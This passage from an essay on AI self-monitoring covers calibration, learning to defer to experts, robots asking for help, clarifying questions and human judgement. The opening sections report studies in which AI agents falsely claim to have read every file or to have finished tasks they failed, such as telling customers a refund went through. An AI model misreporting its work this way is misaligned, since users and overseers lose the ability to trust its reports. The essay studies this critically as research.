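Other agents stop before the work is done and report that they have finished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in 1,140 runs. They asked agents to review collections of files, for example to check a billing service for security problems or to vet mathematical proofs. Each collection was small enough to fit in each model's context window, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room.

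The researchers counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Agents missed at least one file in 68% of runs even by this lenient standard. The final report misled the user in 80% of these incomplete runs. In slightly more than half of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly and falsely claimed to have read everything, and in about another quarter it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

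These agents could have checked their work by comparing their record of opened files with the list of files, whereas a doctor may not know for weeks that a diagnosis is wrong. Smyth and colleagues do not say why the agents did not do this. The agents may have lost track of their own work, or training may have rewarded reports that sound complete.

The problem also occurs in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions. Of these, 37% contained at least one claim about the work that the session's records contradicted or did not support. They also studied cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. About 69% of those claims overstated how well the task had gone.

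Agents seem much less likely to claim success after failing a task when someone can check the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 1,730 failed customer-service tasks by eight model families. Agents claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that it had processed a refund when the database showed none. The share was 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could inspect the phone or connection and find that it still didn't work. Advani cautions that this was the only setting of its kind, so something else about telecom tasks may have caused the difference.

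Other results suggest that agents don't always overclaim. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had models write code to control robots, with camera images and contact feedback to show how the work was going. For the three set-ups with detailed figures, between 88% and 98% of the agents' claims of success were right. In 70 of its 75 attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 never stated whether it had succeeded, and nearly all of those attempts ran until they reached a limit. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), an agent based on the open model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 simulated tasks but failed to report it in 201 of them, and usually kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake only four times.

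### Forecasting success before and during a task

Users would rather know that a model is likely to fail before they pay for the attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models can give that warning.

In the first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then tried to solve them. Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except for a trend towards improvement among the Claude models.

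In the second experiment, a model received nine offers in a row, each for one programming task. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. It could see the results of its earlier attempts. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and ran 512 such sequences. A model that accepted every offer would break even on average, while one that perfectly forecast which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

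All the models remained overconfident, even after seeing themselves fail, but some became much choosier. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. Its forecasts of success had dropped somewhat, and because it was wary of losses, this was enough to make it decline far more offers. It had not become better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero.

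Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational, given their inflated estimates. Each model accepted nearly all the offers above some level of confidence and declined nearly all those below it. A model that cared only about average profit would set this level at 50%. The models set it higher, which economists call risk aversion. Suppose a model with no money so far is indifferent between accepting and declining at 70% confidence. If losing a dollar matters x times as much to it as gaining one, then 0.7 × 1 = 0.3 × x, so x is about 2.3.

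This is a modest form of rationality, because many levels of caution would pass the test. The models also stated their confidence and their decision in the same reply, so a model could simply have written a decision to fit the confidence it had just stated. Still, at least in this experiment, the models lost money mainly because their forecasts were too high, not because they ignored those forecasts.

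In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models tried to fix faults in real software across 499 tasks, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, they estimated their chance of eventual success. For most models, the estimates did not improve as they learned more about each task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which was useful, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason before acting did no better than the others.

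Barkan and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, so the experiments don't show whether programmers would forecast better than the models. The researchers cite a study of trivia and drawings in which language models separated their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better.

### Asking an agent to look for bugs

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder software tasks. One agent did the work, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read files but couldn't run tests. It gave a forecast before the work began, at three points during the work, and after seeing the finished code. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows the average forecasts.

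| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Forecast three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The average forecast chance of success for Gemini's finished work was 77%, but only 22% of it succeeded. Forecasts made after the work also did little to separate good work from bad, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. Forecasts made beforehand did slightly better for all three models, even though the agent had less information. Perhaps a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was, but with only 100 tasks, the differences between the earlier and later forecasts could be due to chance.

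Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. In one task, a book catalogue failed to return a certain identifier, and the proposed one-line fix did not work. The ordinary reviewer found the fix sensible and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would still drop the identifier, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

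That example is better than the average result. Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by almost the same amount for good and bad work, so it didn't help the model find failures. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling the ordinary forecasts would have corrected them more accurately. With Gemini and Claude, forecasts fell further for bad work than for good work, but the difference was not statistically significant. Looking for bugs also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

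The forecasts made during the work seem to contradict the earlier study. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude models grew more confident as they worked, while Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence in Claude's work fell in 97% of cases. This may be because the agent doing the work judged its own progress in the earlier study, while in the later one a separate agent read an unfinished attempt and was told to look for signs of confusion. That agent may have found the work unconvincing simply because it was unfinished. The change in confidence did not reliably warn of failure in either study. In the later one, confidence fell about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed.

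### Later models and trained forecasts

Newer models still misjudge their own performance, though not always by overrating it. *AgentTime* (2026) had agents write programs and estimate their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points, and gave themselves high scores even on tasks they had done badly. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. The procedure may explain part of this difference, because Opus 5 gave its estimate in a separate turn, while the older models gave theirs as they finished the work. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on command-line tasks before starting them. All were overconfident, by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

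A model that rejects more work is not necessarily a better reviewer. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models at reviewing a mix of correct and wrong work. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten at telling them apart, though it rejected only 23% of the wrong work, along with 8% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of the wrong work but also 58% of the correct work, so its verdicts were almost no help in telling which work was correct.

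Training can improve forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate at every step the probability that its whole attempt would succeed. The model made several attempts at each task, and the training penalised each step's forecast by the square of its error, much as Damani and colleagues had done for single answers. On simulated household chores, the model's expected calibration error fell from 42 points to below 12, and it completed as many tasks as before.

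Long attempts usually fail, so an agent's forecasts could score well even if it only lowered its confidence at each step. Hathidara found that, on recorded runs in three simulated environments, a formula using only the number of steps so far and the length of the output predicted the outcome with an area under the curve between 0.79 and 0.86. In two of the three environments, the formula did at least as well as the trained agent's confidence.

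To separate these effects, Hathidara compared forecasts from the first few steps, and also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. From the first step, the trained agent's forecasts distinguished tasks it was likely to fail, but they were much less accurate at distinguishing which of several attempts at one task would fail. The forecasts could therefore help a user decide whether to give the agent a task. An hour into the task, a user deciding whether to intervene would learn little more from them than from the elapsed time.

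## Passing a case to a person

A forecast of failure gives a program a reason to seek help, but it doesn't show whether help would improve the result. A program that is 70% sure of a diagnosis should pass the case to a specialist who would be right 90% of the time, but keep it if the only person available would be right 65% of the time. To choose well, the program has to estimate both its own and the person's chance of being right, and decide whether the difference is worth the person's time.

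### Comparing the program with the expert

Chow's rule for setting a confidence threshold gives every refusal a known cost. That works if the radiologist who receives the refused cases never makes a mistake. Research on *learning to defer* drops this assumption and counts the expert's errors too. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the cost of passing on a case in this form:

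cost of deferring = α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if the expert is right) + β

Here α (alpha) is the harm done by an expert's error and β (beta) is the price of consulting the expert. Nobody knows beforehand whether the expert will be wrong, so the program has to use a probability. In the earlier hospital example, an error cost 10 units and a radiologist's time cost 1. If an error costs the same whoever makes it, the average costs are:

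cost of answering = 10 × (1 − program's chance of being right)

cost of asking = 1 + 10 × (1 − expert's chance of being right)

At 70% confidence, answering has an expected loss of 3 units. Asking an expert who is right 90% of the time has an expected loss of 2 units, 1 for asking and 1 for the expert's possible errors, so the program should ask. If the expert is right 65% of the time, the expected loss is 1 + 3.5, or 4.5 units, so the program should answer. With these losses, asking is worthwhile only if the expert is more than 10 percentage points more likely to be right than the program. Under Chow's rule, the program would have declined to answer in both situations, because 70% is below the rule's threshold of 90%.

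The cases most worth passing on aren't always the ones with the lowest confidence, as these three X-rays show.

| X-ray | Program right | Radiologist right | Cost of answering | Cost of asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious pneumonia | 97% | 99% | 0.3 | 1.1 | Answer |
| Faint rib fracture | 80% | 98% | 2.0 | 1.2 | Ask |
| Badly blurred image | 45% | 50% | 5.5 | 6.0 | Answer |

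A program that reads X-rays may be least sure about a blurred image, but a radiologist can't see much in it either. Taking another X-ray would probably be better than letting the program decide or passing the image to the radiologist, but the rule for passing on cases only compares the options its designers gave it.

In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary rejection, in which a program hands over cases without considering who will receive them. They report that the program that had learned to defer was more accurate at every rate of deferral and adapted to the strengths and weaknesses of the decision-maker who received its cases. The best combinations of program and decision-maker were also more accurate than either the decision-maker or an ordinary program alone.

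Mozannar and Sontag gave the method a firmer mathematical basis in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Their program learns from past cases that include the correct answer and the expert's decision. It treats "defer" as one more label alongside the possible diagnoses. Training rewards the program for putting probability on the correct diagnosis, and also on "defer" whenever the expert got that case right.

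With enough data and a flexible enough network, each output becomes proportional to the chance that its label will earn credit. Suppose two possible diagnoses have chances of 70% and 30%, and the expert has a 90% chance of being right. These add up to 190, so the outputs are 37% and 16% for the diagnoses and 47% for "defer", and the program defers. If the expert's chance is 65%, the total is 165, the outputs become 42%, 18% and 39%, and the program gives the first diagnosis. This version has no penalty for using the expert's time, but the program can make the comparison without anyone telling it how good the expert is.

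The program needs a record of the expert's decisions, but hospitals have many doctors, who change jobs and improve with practice. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites methods for choosing among several experts, handling experts who vary over time, and controlling how much work each one gets. These methods address McCarthy's point that a program needs to know whom to ask.

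A record also has gaps. If it covers only adult patients, it may show that two radiologists are equally accurate, although one of them trained in paediatrics. If the next patient is a newborn, the program has no good estimate of how likely it or either radiologist is to be right. A person might choose the radiologist trained in paediatrics, but a program that learns only from past decisions has no information about that training.

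### Radiology's Last Exam

Radiologists in India have built a test of whether chatbots leave a diagnosis to someone else when they should. The first version, from *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), used 50 difficult cases chosen to separate novices from experts. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that board-certified radiologists got 83% of the cases right and trainees got 45%. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51% through its web page and averaged 57% over three runs through the interface for programmers.

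These figures illustrate the deferral rule well. With the hospital's costs, a model that is right 57% of the time loses 4.3 units by answering. Asking a radiologist would cost 2.7 units, but asking a trainee would cost 6.5. The same model should therefore ask one person in the department and not another. (The figures are averages for unusually hard cases, and the model might do better than the radiologists on some of them.)

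The second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the team at Ashoka University's CRASH Lab tested 16 models and compared them with a panel of radiologists. For each case, a model gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

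On the main measure, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, and nearly as accurate as the radiologists, but it scored at least 230 points less than they did. Its confidence must therefore have been a worse guide to its errors than the radiologists' confidence was to theirs.

If gains and losses are equal at every level of confidence, the scoring rewards a model for overstating its confidence. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it stakes 10 points, it gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points on average, but if it stakes 5, it gains only 1. It scores best by claiming full confidence whenever it is more than 50% sure and answering "I don't know" otherwise. A high score would then show that the model can distinguish answers above 50% from those below, but not that it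 can distinguish 60% from 95%. The squared penalty that Damani and colleagues used in training avoids this problem.

A separate handover index combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on this index. Three different models led on accuracy, confidence-weighted score and handover, so a hospital that chose by accuracy would not have got the model with the highest handover score.

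The main score does not reflect whether the radiologists could have solved the cases the program left unanswered. "I don't know" earns zero either way, and the radiologists themselves earned less than half of the available points. The evidence is also secondhand, from a news report. The research team has announced a full scientific publication, which should make it easier to judge how the index treats cases that no one can solve.

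The weakest models, which were open-weight models (which anyone can download) and models trained specially for medicine, attempted nearly every case instead of handing it over, and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Other tests on medical images found similar overconfidence. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) examines why stated confidence fails as a way to decide which brain scans to pass on, and cites audits in which average confidence on wrong answers ranged from 82% to 97%. As with Program B, a confidence cut-off might still catch the errors, but a hospital would have to set it within a very narrow range and check that it worked for its own patients.

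Some medical models answer even without a usable image. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models by replacing breast X-rays with a blank image, an unrelated photo or no image at all, and offering a "none of the above" option. When rating images on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks, InternVL and Qwen chose that option 75% to 100% of the time. Lingshu chose it only for the unrelated photo, and MedGemma never chose it. An ordinary file check could catch a missing image, but not a sharp, valid image of the wrong thing.

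### A robot that asks which bowl

Experts can be wrong about a diagnosis, but people usually know what they want. If someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, even a very skilled robot can't work out which one the person meant, but the person can easily say.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a method for such situations called KnowNo. The robot's planner is a language model, and it chooses each action in four steps:

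1. The planner writes up to four different actions that might come next, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The planner gives each option a probability, as it would on a multiple-choice test.
3. Conformal prediction keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off, which the researchers set using 400 situations with known right answers.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it shows them to a person, who picks one or stops the robot.

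Suppose the cut-off is 20%, and the planner gives 50% to the plastic bowl, 35% to the metal bowl and 5% to each of the other three options. Both bowls pass, so the robot asks. If the planner gives the plastic bowl 90%, nothing else can pass and the robot goes ahead.

A task with several steps can go wrong at any of them, so Ren and colleagues score each practice sequence by its weakest step. If the planner gave the right actions scores of 90%, 40% and 80%, the sequence scores 40%. They use these sequence scores to choose a cut-off that keeps the right action at every step for the share of tasks the user specified.

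The table shows the results for two real robots. The first sorted three items of toy food according to a person's tastes, which the planner knew only in part. The second fetched things and threw them away in an office kitchen. The simpler method adds options, most probable first, until their total probability passes a fixed threshold. The researchers tuned this threshold to make the plans as reliable as KnowNo's.

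| Robot and method | Tasks completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of tasks |
| Sorting, simpler method | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of tasks |
| Sorting, no help | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 51% | Never |

Asking a person questions roughly doubled the sorting robot's success rate. But the person had to stay nearby, because the robot asked questions in all but 8% of tasks. Many instructions were ambiguous on purpose, so a robot in an ordinary home might ask less.

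In the kitchen tests, the robot's plans were right 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but it completed only 76% of the tasks. A correct plan can still fail if the robot can't carry it out or has misidentified an object, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover these failures. Under this method, a gripper that keeps slipping wouldn't prompt the robot to ask for help, although an onlooker would see the problem at once.

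A worse planner can still meet the guarantee by asking for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced the robot's planner with GPT-3.5, an older model with a strong bias towards certain option letters, the plans were still right 87% of the time, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of tasks.

KnowNo also assumes that the person always picks the right option, which in the deferral rule means setting the expert's chance of being right at 100%. That is reasonable when the robot asks which snack someone prefers, but less so when it asks whether a bowl is safe to heat. Ren and colleagues list accounting for human error as future work.

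### How often coding agents ask

Agents that write software face the same kind of ambiguity, because clients and managers leave details out of their requests. Anthropic trains its agent, Claude Code, to ask clarifying questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared how often the agent stopped to ask with how often users interrupted it in about 500,000 sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

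This suggests that the agent's questions depend partly on how difficult the task is. Anthropic points out that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features of the product may affect how often it asks. An agent that simply asked one question for every ten files it changed would also ask more questions on complex tasks. A better test would compare sessions in which the agent asked with similar ones in which it didn't, and check which went wrong.

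In 35% of the cases where the agent stopped, it offered a choice between approaches. In 21% it wanted diagnostic information or test results, in 13% it needed to clarify a vague request, in 12% it lacked a password or other access, and in 11% it wanted approval before acting. Stopping for lack of a password is no evidence of whether an agent can judge its own competence, since it can't continue without one. Stopping to clarify a vague request is better evidence, because the agent could have guessed and carried on.

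Users interrupted the agent for reasons it had presumably missed. In 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Another copy of Claude sorted both lists of reasons, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Researchers can design a test in which every task is missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models this way, giving each 100 sessions of office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The results vary too much between models to support a general claim about whether agents ask. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

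When these agents did ask questions, they started late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first halfway through. Some gaps become visible only after work has started, but an agent that asks late may have to redo what it has already built.

Russell and Wefald's rule for computations also applies to questions. A question is worth asking only if the answer is likely to save more time than asking takes. Suppose an agent is building a booking form and thinks there is a 60% chance that the client wants British dates and a 40% chance of American ones. If a wrong guess would take 20 minutes to fix, guessing British wastes 8 minutes on average, so a question that takes 2 minutes of the client's time is worthwhile. If the agent is just as uncertain but the fix takes 3 minutes, guessing wastes only 1.2 minutes on average,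 and the agent should guess.

Counting questions is therefore a poor measure of their quality. *ClarEval* (2026) takes clear programming problems and leaves out details, removes constraints or replaces exact terms with vague ones, so researchers know what is missing and can check whether an agent asks about it. But its standard instructions tell the agent to ask when something is unclear, so it tests whether agents can find a gap when told to look, not whether they would look without being told.

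*SWE-Clar* (2026) gives 100 incomplete software projects to recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It scores how well they understand the requirements separately from whether the finished software passes every test. This is useful because an agent can ask all the right questions and then write bad code, or ask none and guess correctly. However, another language model plays the client, and it doesn't lose patience with questions as a person might. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains agents to ask better questions about software tasks while taking up less of the user's time.

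### Too many requests

Passing more cases to a person takes more of their time and can make them less accurate. Suppose a program passes 20 of a hospital's 200 X-rays to a night radiologist, who spends five minutes on each, or 100 minutes in all. If the hospital makes the program more cautious and it passes on 80, the same care would take her 6 hours and 40 minutes. She may well speed up, and her accuracy may fall from 90% to 80%.

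Whether the radiologist is hurried changes which cases the program should send her. At 75% confidence, the program's expected loss is 2.5 units if it answers, 2 if it asks her when she is unhurried, and 3 if it asks her when she is hurried. Each extra request can make the others less useful, so a program that judges every case separately will ask too often.

Frequent requests for approval also change how people respond to them. By default, Claude Code requires users to approve every action, whether or not the agent is unsure. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way.

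That seems right, but it puts the burden of noticing trouble back on the person. Noticing it is also hardest on complex tasks, where it matters most. In other companies' uses of Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. According to Anthropic, one likely reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

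### Taking over at short notice

A radiologist can usually take a few minutes over an image, but a driver may have only seconds. Some automated cars drive themselves on suitable roads but need the person behind the wheel to take over in situations the car can't handle. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 300 metres during a ten-second warning and 90 metres during a three-second one. In that time, a driver who was reading has to look up, work out what is wrong and choose what to do.

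A driver's chance of safely taking over from a self-driving car depends on how much notice the car gives. Suppose the car has a 95% chance of getting through some roadworks safely. A driver with ten seconds' notice might have a 99.9% chance, and one with three seconds' notice 85%. Handing over would then be safer than carrying on if the driver gets ten seconds' notice, but more dangerous if the driver gets only three. A car that waits until it is nearly certain to fail may leave the driver too little time to help. It would do better to request a handover while its confidence is still fairly high, even though some requests will be unnecessary, and to slow down and stop safely if it has left the request too late.

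People may also lose the skills they need to take over. The Decoder describes a Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. An observational study can't rule out other causes, and these doctors had help with every patient, not only the easy ones. But if the effect is real, a deferral rule that relies on the doctors' accuracy from last year will overestimate their current accuracy.

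### Misreading the machine's confidence

Many systems leave it to the user to decide whether to check an answer. That works only if people can tell from an answer how much the model knows. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to read a model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more trusting even though the answers were no better. Their estimates became more accurate when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence.

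A useful signal can therefore be lost before it reaches the person. A model may give an answer a probability of 55% and still explain it as assuredly as an answer at 95%. Changing the wording to match the model's internal confidence helps only as far as that confidence is accurate, because a model that is confidently wrong would then mislead people more consistently.

Experts can also be misled by a program's wrong advice, but they seem to resist it better than less experienced readers. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on research led by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital, in which people read chest images with advice from language models. Good explanations led readers to accept correct advice, but could also lead them to rely on wrong suggestions. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions,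 and expertise protected them more than confidence did. A program that passes on a case with a persuasive but wrong diagnosis may therefore make the person who receives it less accurate, particularly if that person is a trainee. Hospitals could have radiologists record their own reading before they see the program's.

The same research suggests that a program may not need to hand over the whole case. When experts described the images in writing, the models' accuracy rose from 27% to 76%. The models seem to have had more trouble identifying what was in the images than interpreting it. A program that could detect this problem would only need to ask the radiologist to describe the image.

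## Whether self-monitoring amounts to judgement

Suppose a hospital's program passed every X-ray it would misread to someone who could read it, and read the rest itself. It would be doing what the radiologist does when she phones a colleague about the newborn. People could still disagree about whether the program showed judgement, partly because the word has two meanings.

Judgement can mean seeing that a rule doesn't fit the case at hand. A nurse may know that a resting heart rate of 140 is abnormal, but ignore the rule because her patient is two days old. Judgement can also mean taking seriously what is at stake. The nurse checks again because she knows the baby will suffer if she is wrong, even though she hasn't been instructed to. Someone can have the first ability without the second. A surgeon who sees that an operation is unnecessary but performs it for the fee is good at spotting exceptions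 but has bad judgement.

### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that computers have no judgement, mainly because nothing is at stake for them. He called what they do well "reckoning", or calculation. His talk abstract, *Reckoning and Judgment*, describes judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". He expected AI to produce reckoning systems that would change the world, but saw nothing in the field that came close to judgement.

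In the 1980s, Smith developed the first reflective programming language, in which a program can inspect and change its own workings. But he argued that a system can represent the world, and itself, without understanding what those representations are about.

In *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, Keer (2022) quotes an example from Smith's 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for his own, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. It can't tell the difference between the stick the user meant and whatever is in the slot.

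A hospital could have the same problem if a technician mixed up two patients' X-rays. The program's 98% confidence would concern the image in the file. A radiologist would withdraw her report when she heard of the mix-up, even if she had described the image perfectly, because the report is about the patient. Smith calls this deference, by which he means giving the world precedence when a representation disagrees with it, not passing a case to someone else. He also thought that a system with judgement must care about the difference between the representation and the world. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes him as saying that most computer systems "don't give a damn."

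An engineer could have the program compare the name on the image with the name on the request, which would catch this mix-up but not a scanner that saves yesterday's image under the right name. The radiologist doesn't need a separate rule for each mishap, because she wants to know what is wrong with the patient, and anything that bears on that can make her stop. If this is right, caring has a practical use, because it gives her a reason to look for problems that nobody has listed.

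Mitchell makes a similar point with a children's book in which Grover, one of the Muppets, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He opens a door marked "Everything Else" and steps outside. She thinks AI still can't deal reliably with "everything else".

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define a mental ability by what it does. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) defines metacognition this way, as the capacity to monitor, evaluate, control and adapt one's own activity. A functionalist can therefore say that a program does everything a patient needs it to do if it reliably detects its limits and acts on them, even if, like a smoke alarm, it doesn't care about the outcome.

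On this view, responsibility lies with the people and institutions around the machine, so a hospital is responsible for its X-ray program just as it is for its smoke alarms. Ji and colleagues argue that people become accountable for a system's warnings through the workflow in which they use them.

This reply depends on the program being reliable, and Smith's argument gives a reason to doubt that it will be when the stakes change. Suppose the program answers whenever it is more than 90% sure, a threshold based on the hospital's estimate of the harm a wrong answer would do. If a patient is due in surgery in ten minutes and a wrong reading could kill him, a radiologist who is told this looks again. The program still answers at 92%, because the estimate it was given has not changed. MYCIN had a similar gap, since it had no variable for death.

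The functionalist can treat this as a missing input. A better program would read the surgery schedule and give errors more weight. On this view, experiments can largely settle whether designers can cover enough of these cases without building something that is concerned for the patient. But even if the program were reliable, it would still be an open question whether a system with nothing at stake should make decisions that seriously affect people. A defendant might reasonably want a judge who understands what prison is, even if a formula were slightly more accurate.

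### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a person who rightly overrules a formula. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age and habits to calculate a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction.

The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to matter in most predictions, so its confidence stays at 90%. A detector for unfamiliar inputs would not flag the case either, because the professor's age and habits are ordinary. Monitoring can't reveal a fact that has no effect on anything the system can observe. A language model could use the fact if someone mentioned it, since its input can be any text, but otherwise it would need a reason to ask.

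But Meehl generally favoured formulas over expert opinion, and his example depends on an obvious, decisive fact. Many cases only seem exceptional. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right. If an expert overrules it only in ten broken-leg cases, all of which it got wrong, the total rises to 810. If she also overrules it in 100 cases that seem special but aren't, she loses about 80 right answers and gains about 20, so the total falls to about 750. Overruling yes-or-no predictions helps only if the formula is wrong more than half the time in the cases the expert picks.

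Experts generally predict no better than formulas. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas almost always did at least as well as informal judgement. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of studies on human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did in 6% to 16%.

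These reviews mostly compare an expert's prediction with a formula's, so they don't directly show what happens when an expert sees the formula's recommendation and occasionally overrules it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this with judges in a US city who decided whether defendants should stay in jail before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. The judges' success was difficult to measure because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to estimate these missing outcomes.

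Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so they must have used information it lacked or used the same information better. People can therefore find real exceptions, but for most of the judges, the sense that a defendant was an exception was only weak evidence that the defendant was one.

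A court might do better by letting only successful judges override the algorithm. To identify them, it would need enough past decisions by each judge to separate skill from luck, and some way to estimate the outcomes nobody observed.

### Answerable to whom?

Judges answer to the public in a way that algorithms don't, particularly when they have to win elections. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They soon returned to their usual behaviour, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the public gained little from the judges' response to scrutiny.

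Algorithms can also make judges feel less accountable. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. This fits the idea that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because the judge can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime.

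Fear of blame is different from the commitment Smith had in mind, and he described judgement as a standard people should aspire to, so these findings don't refute him. But they do weaken the practical case for handing a decision to a person simply because people are capable of judgement, since that person may not exercise it.

### Wisdom as managing strategies

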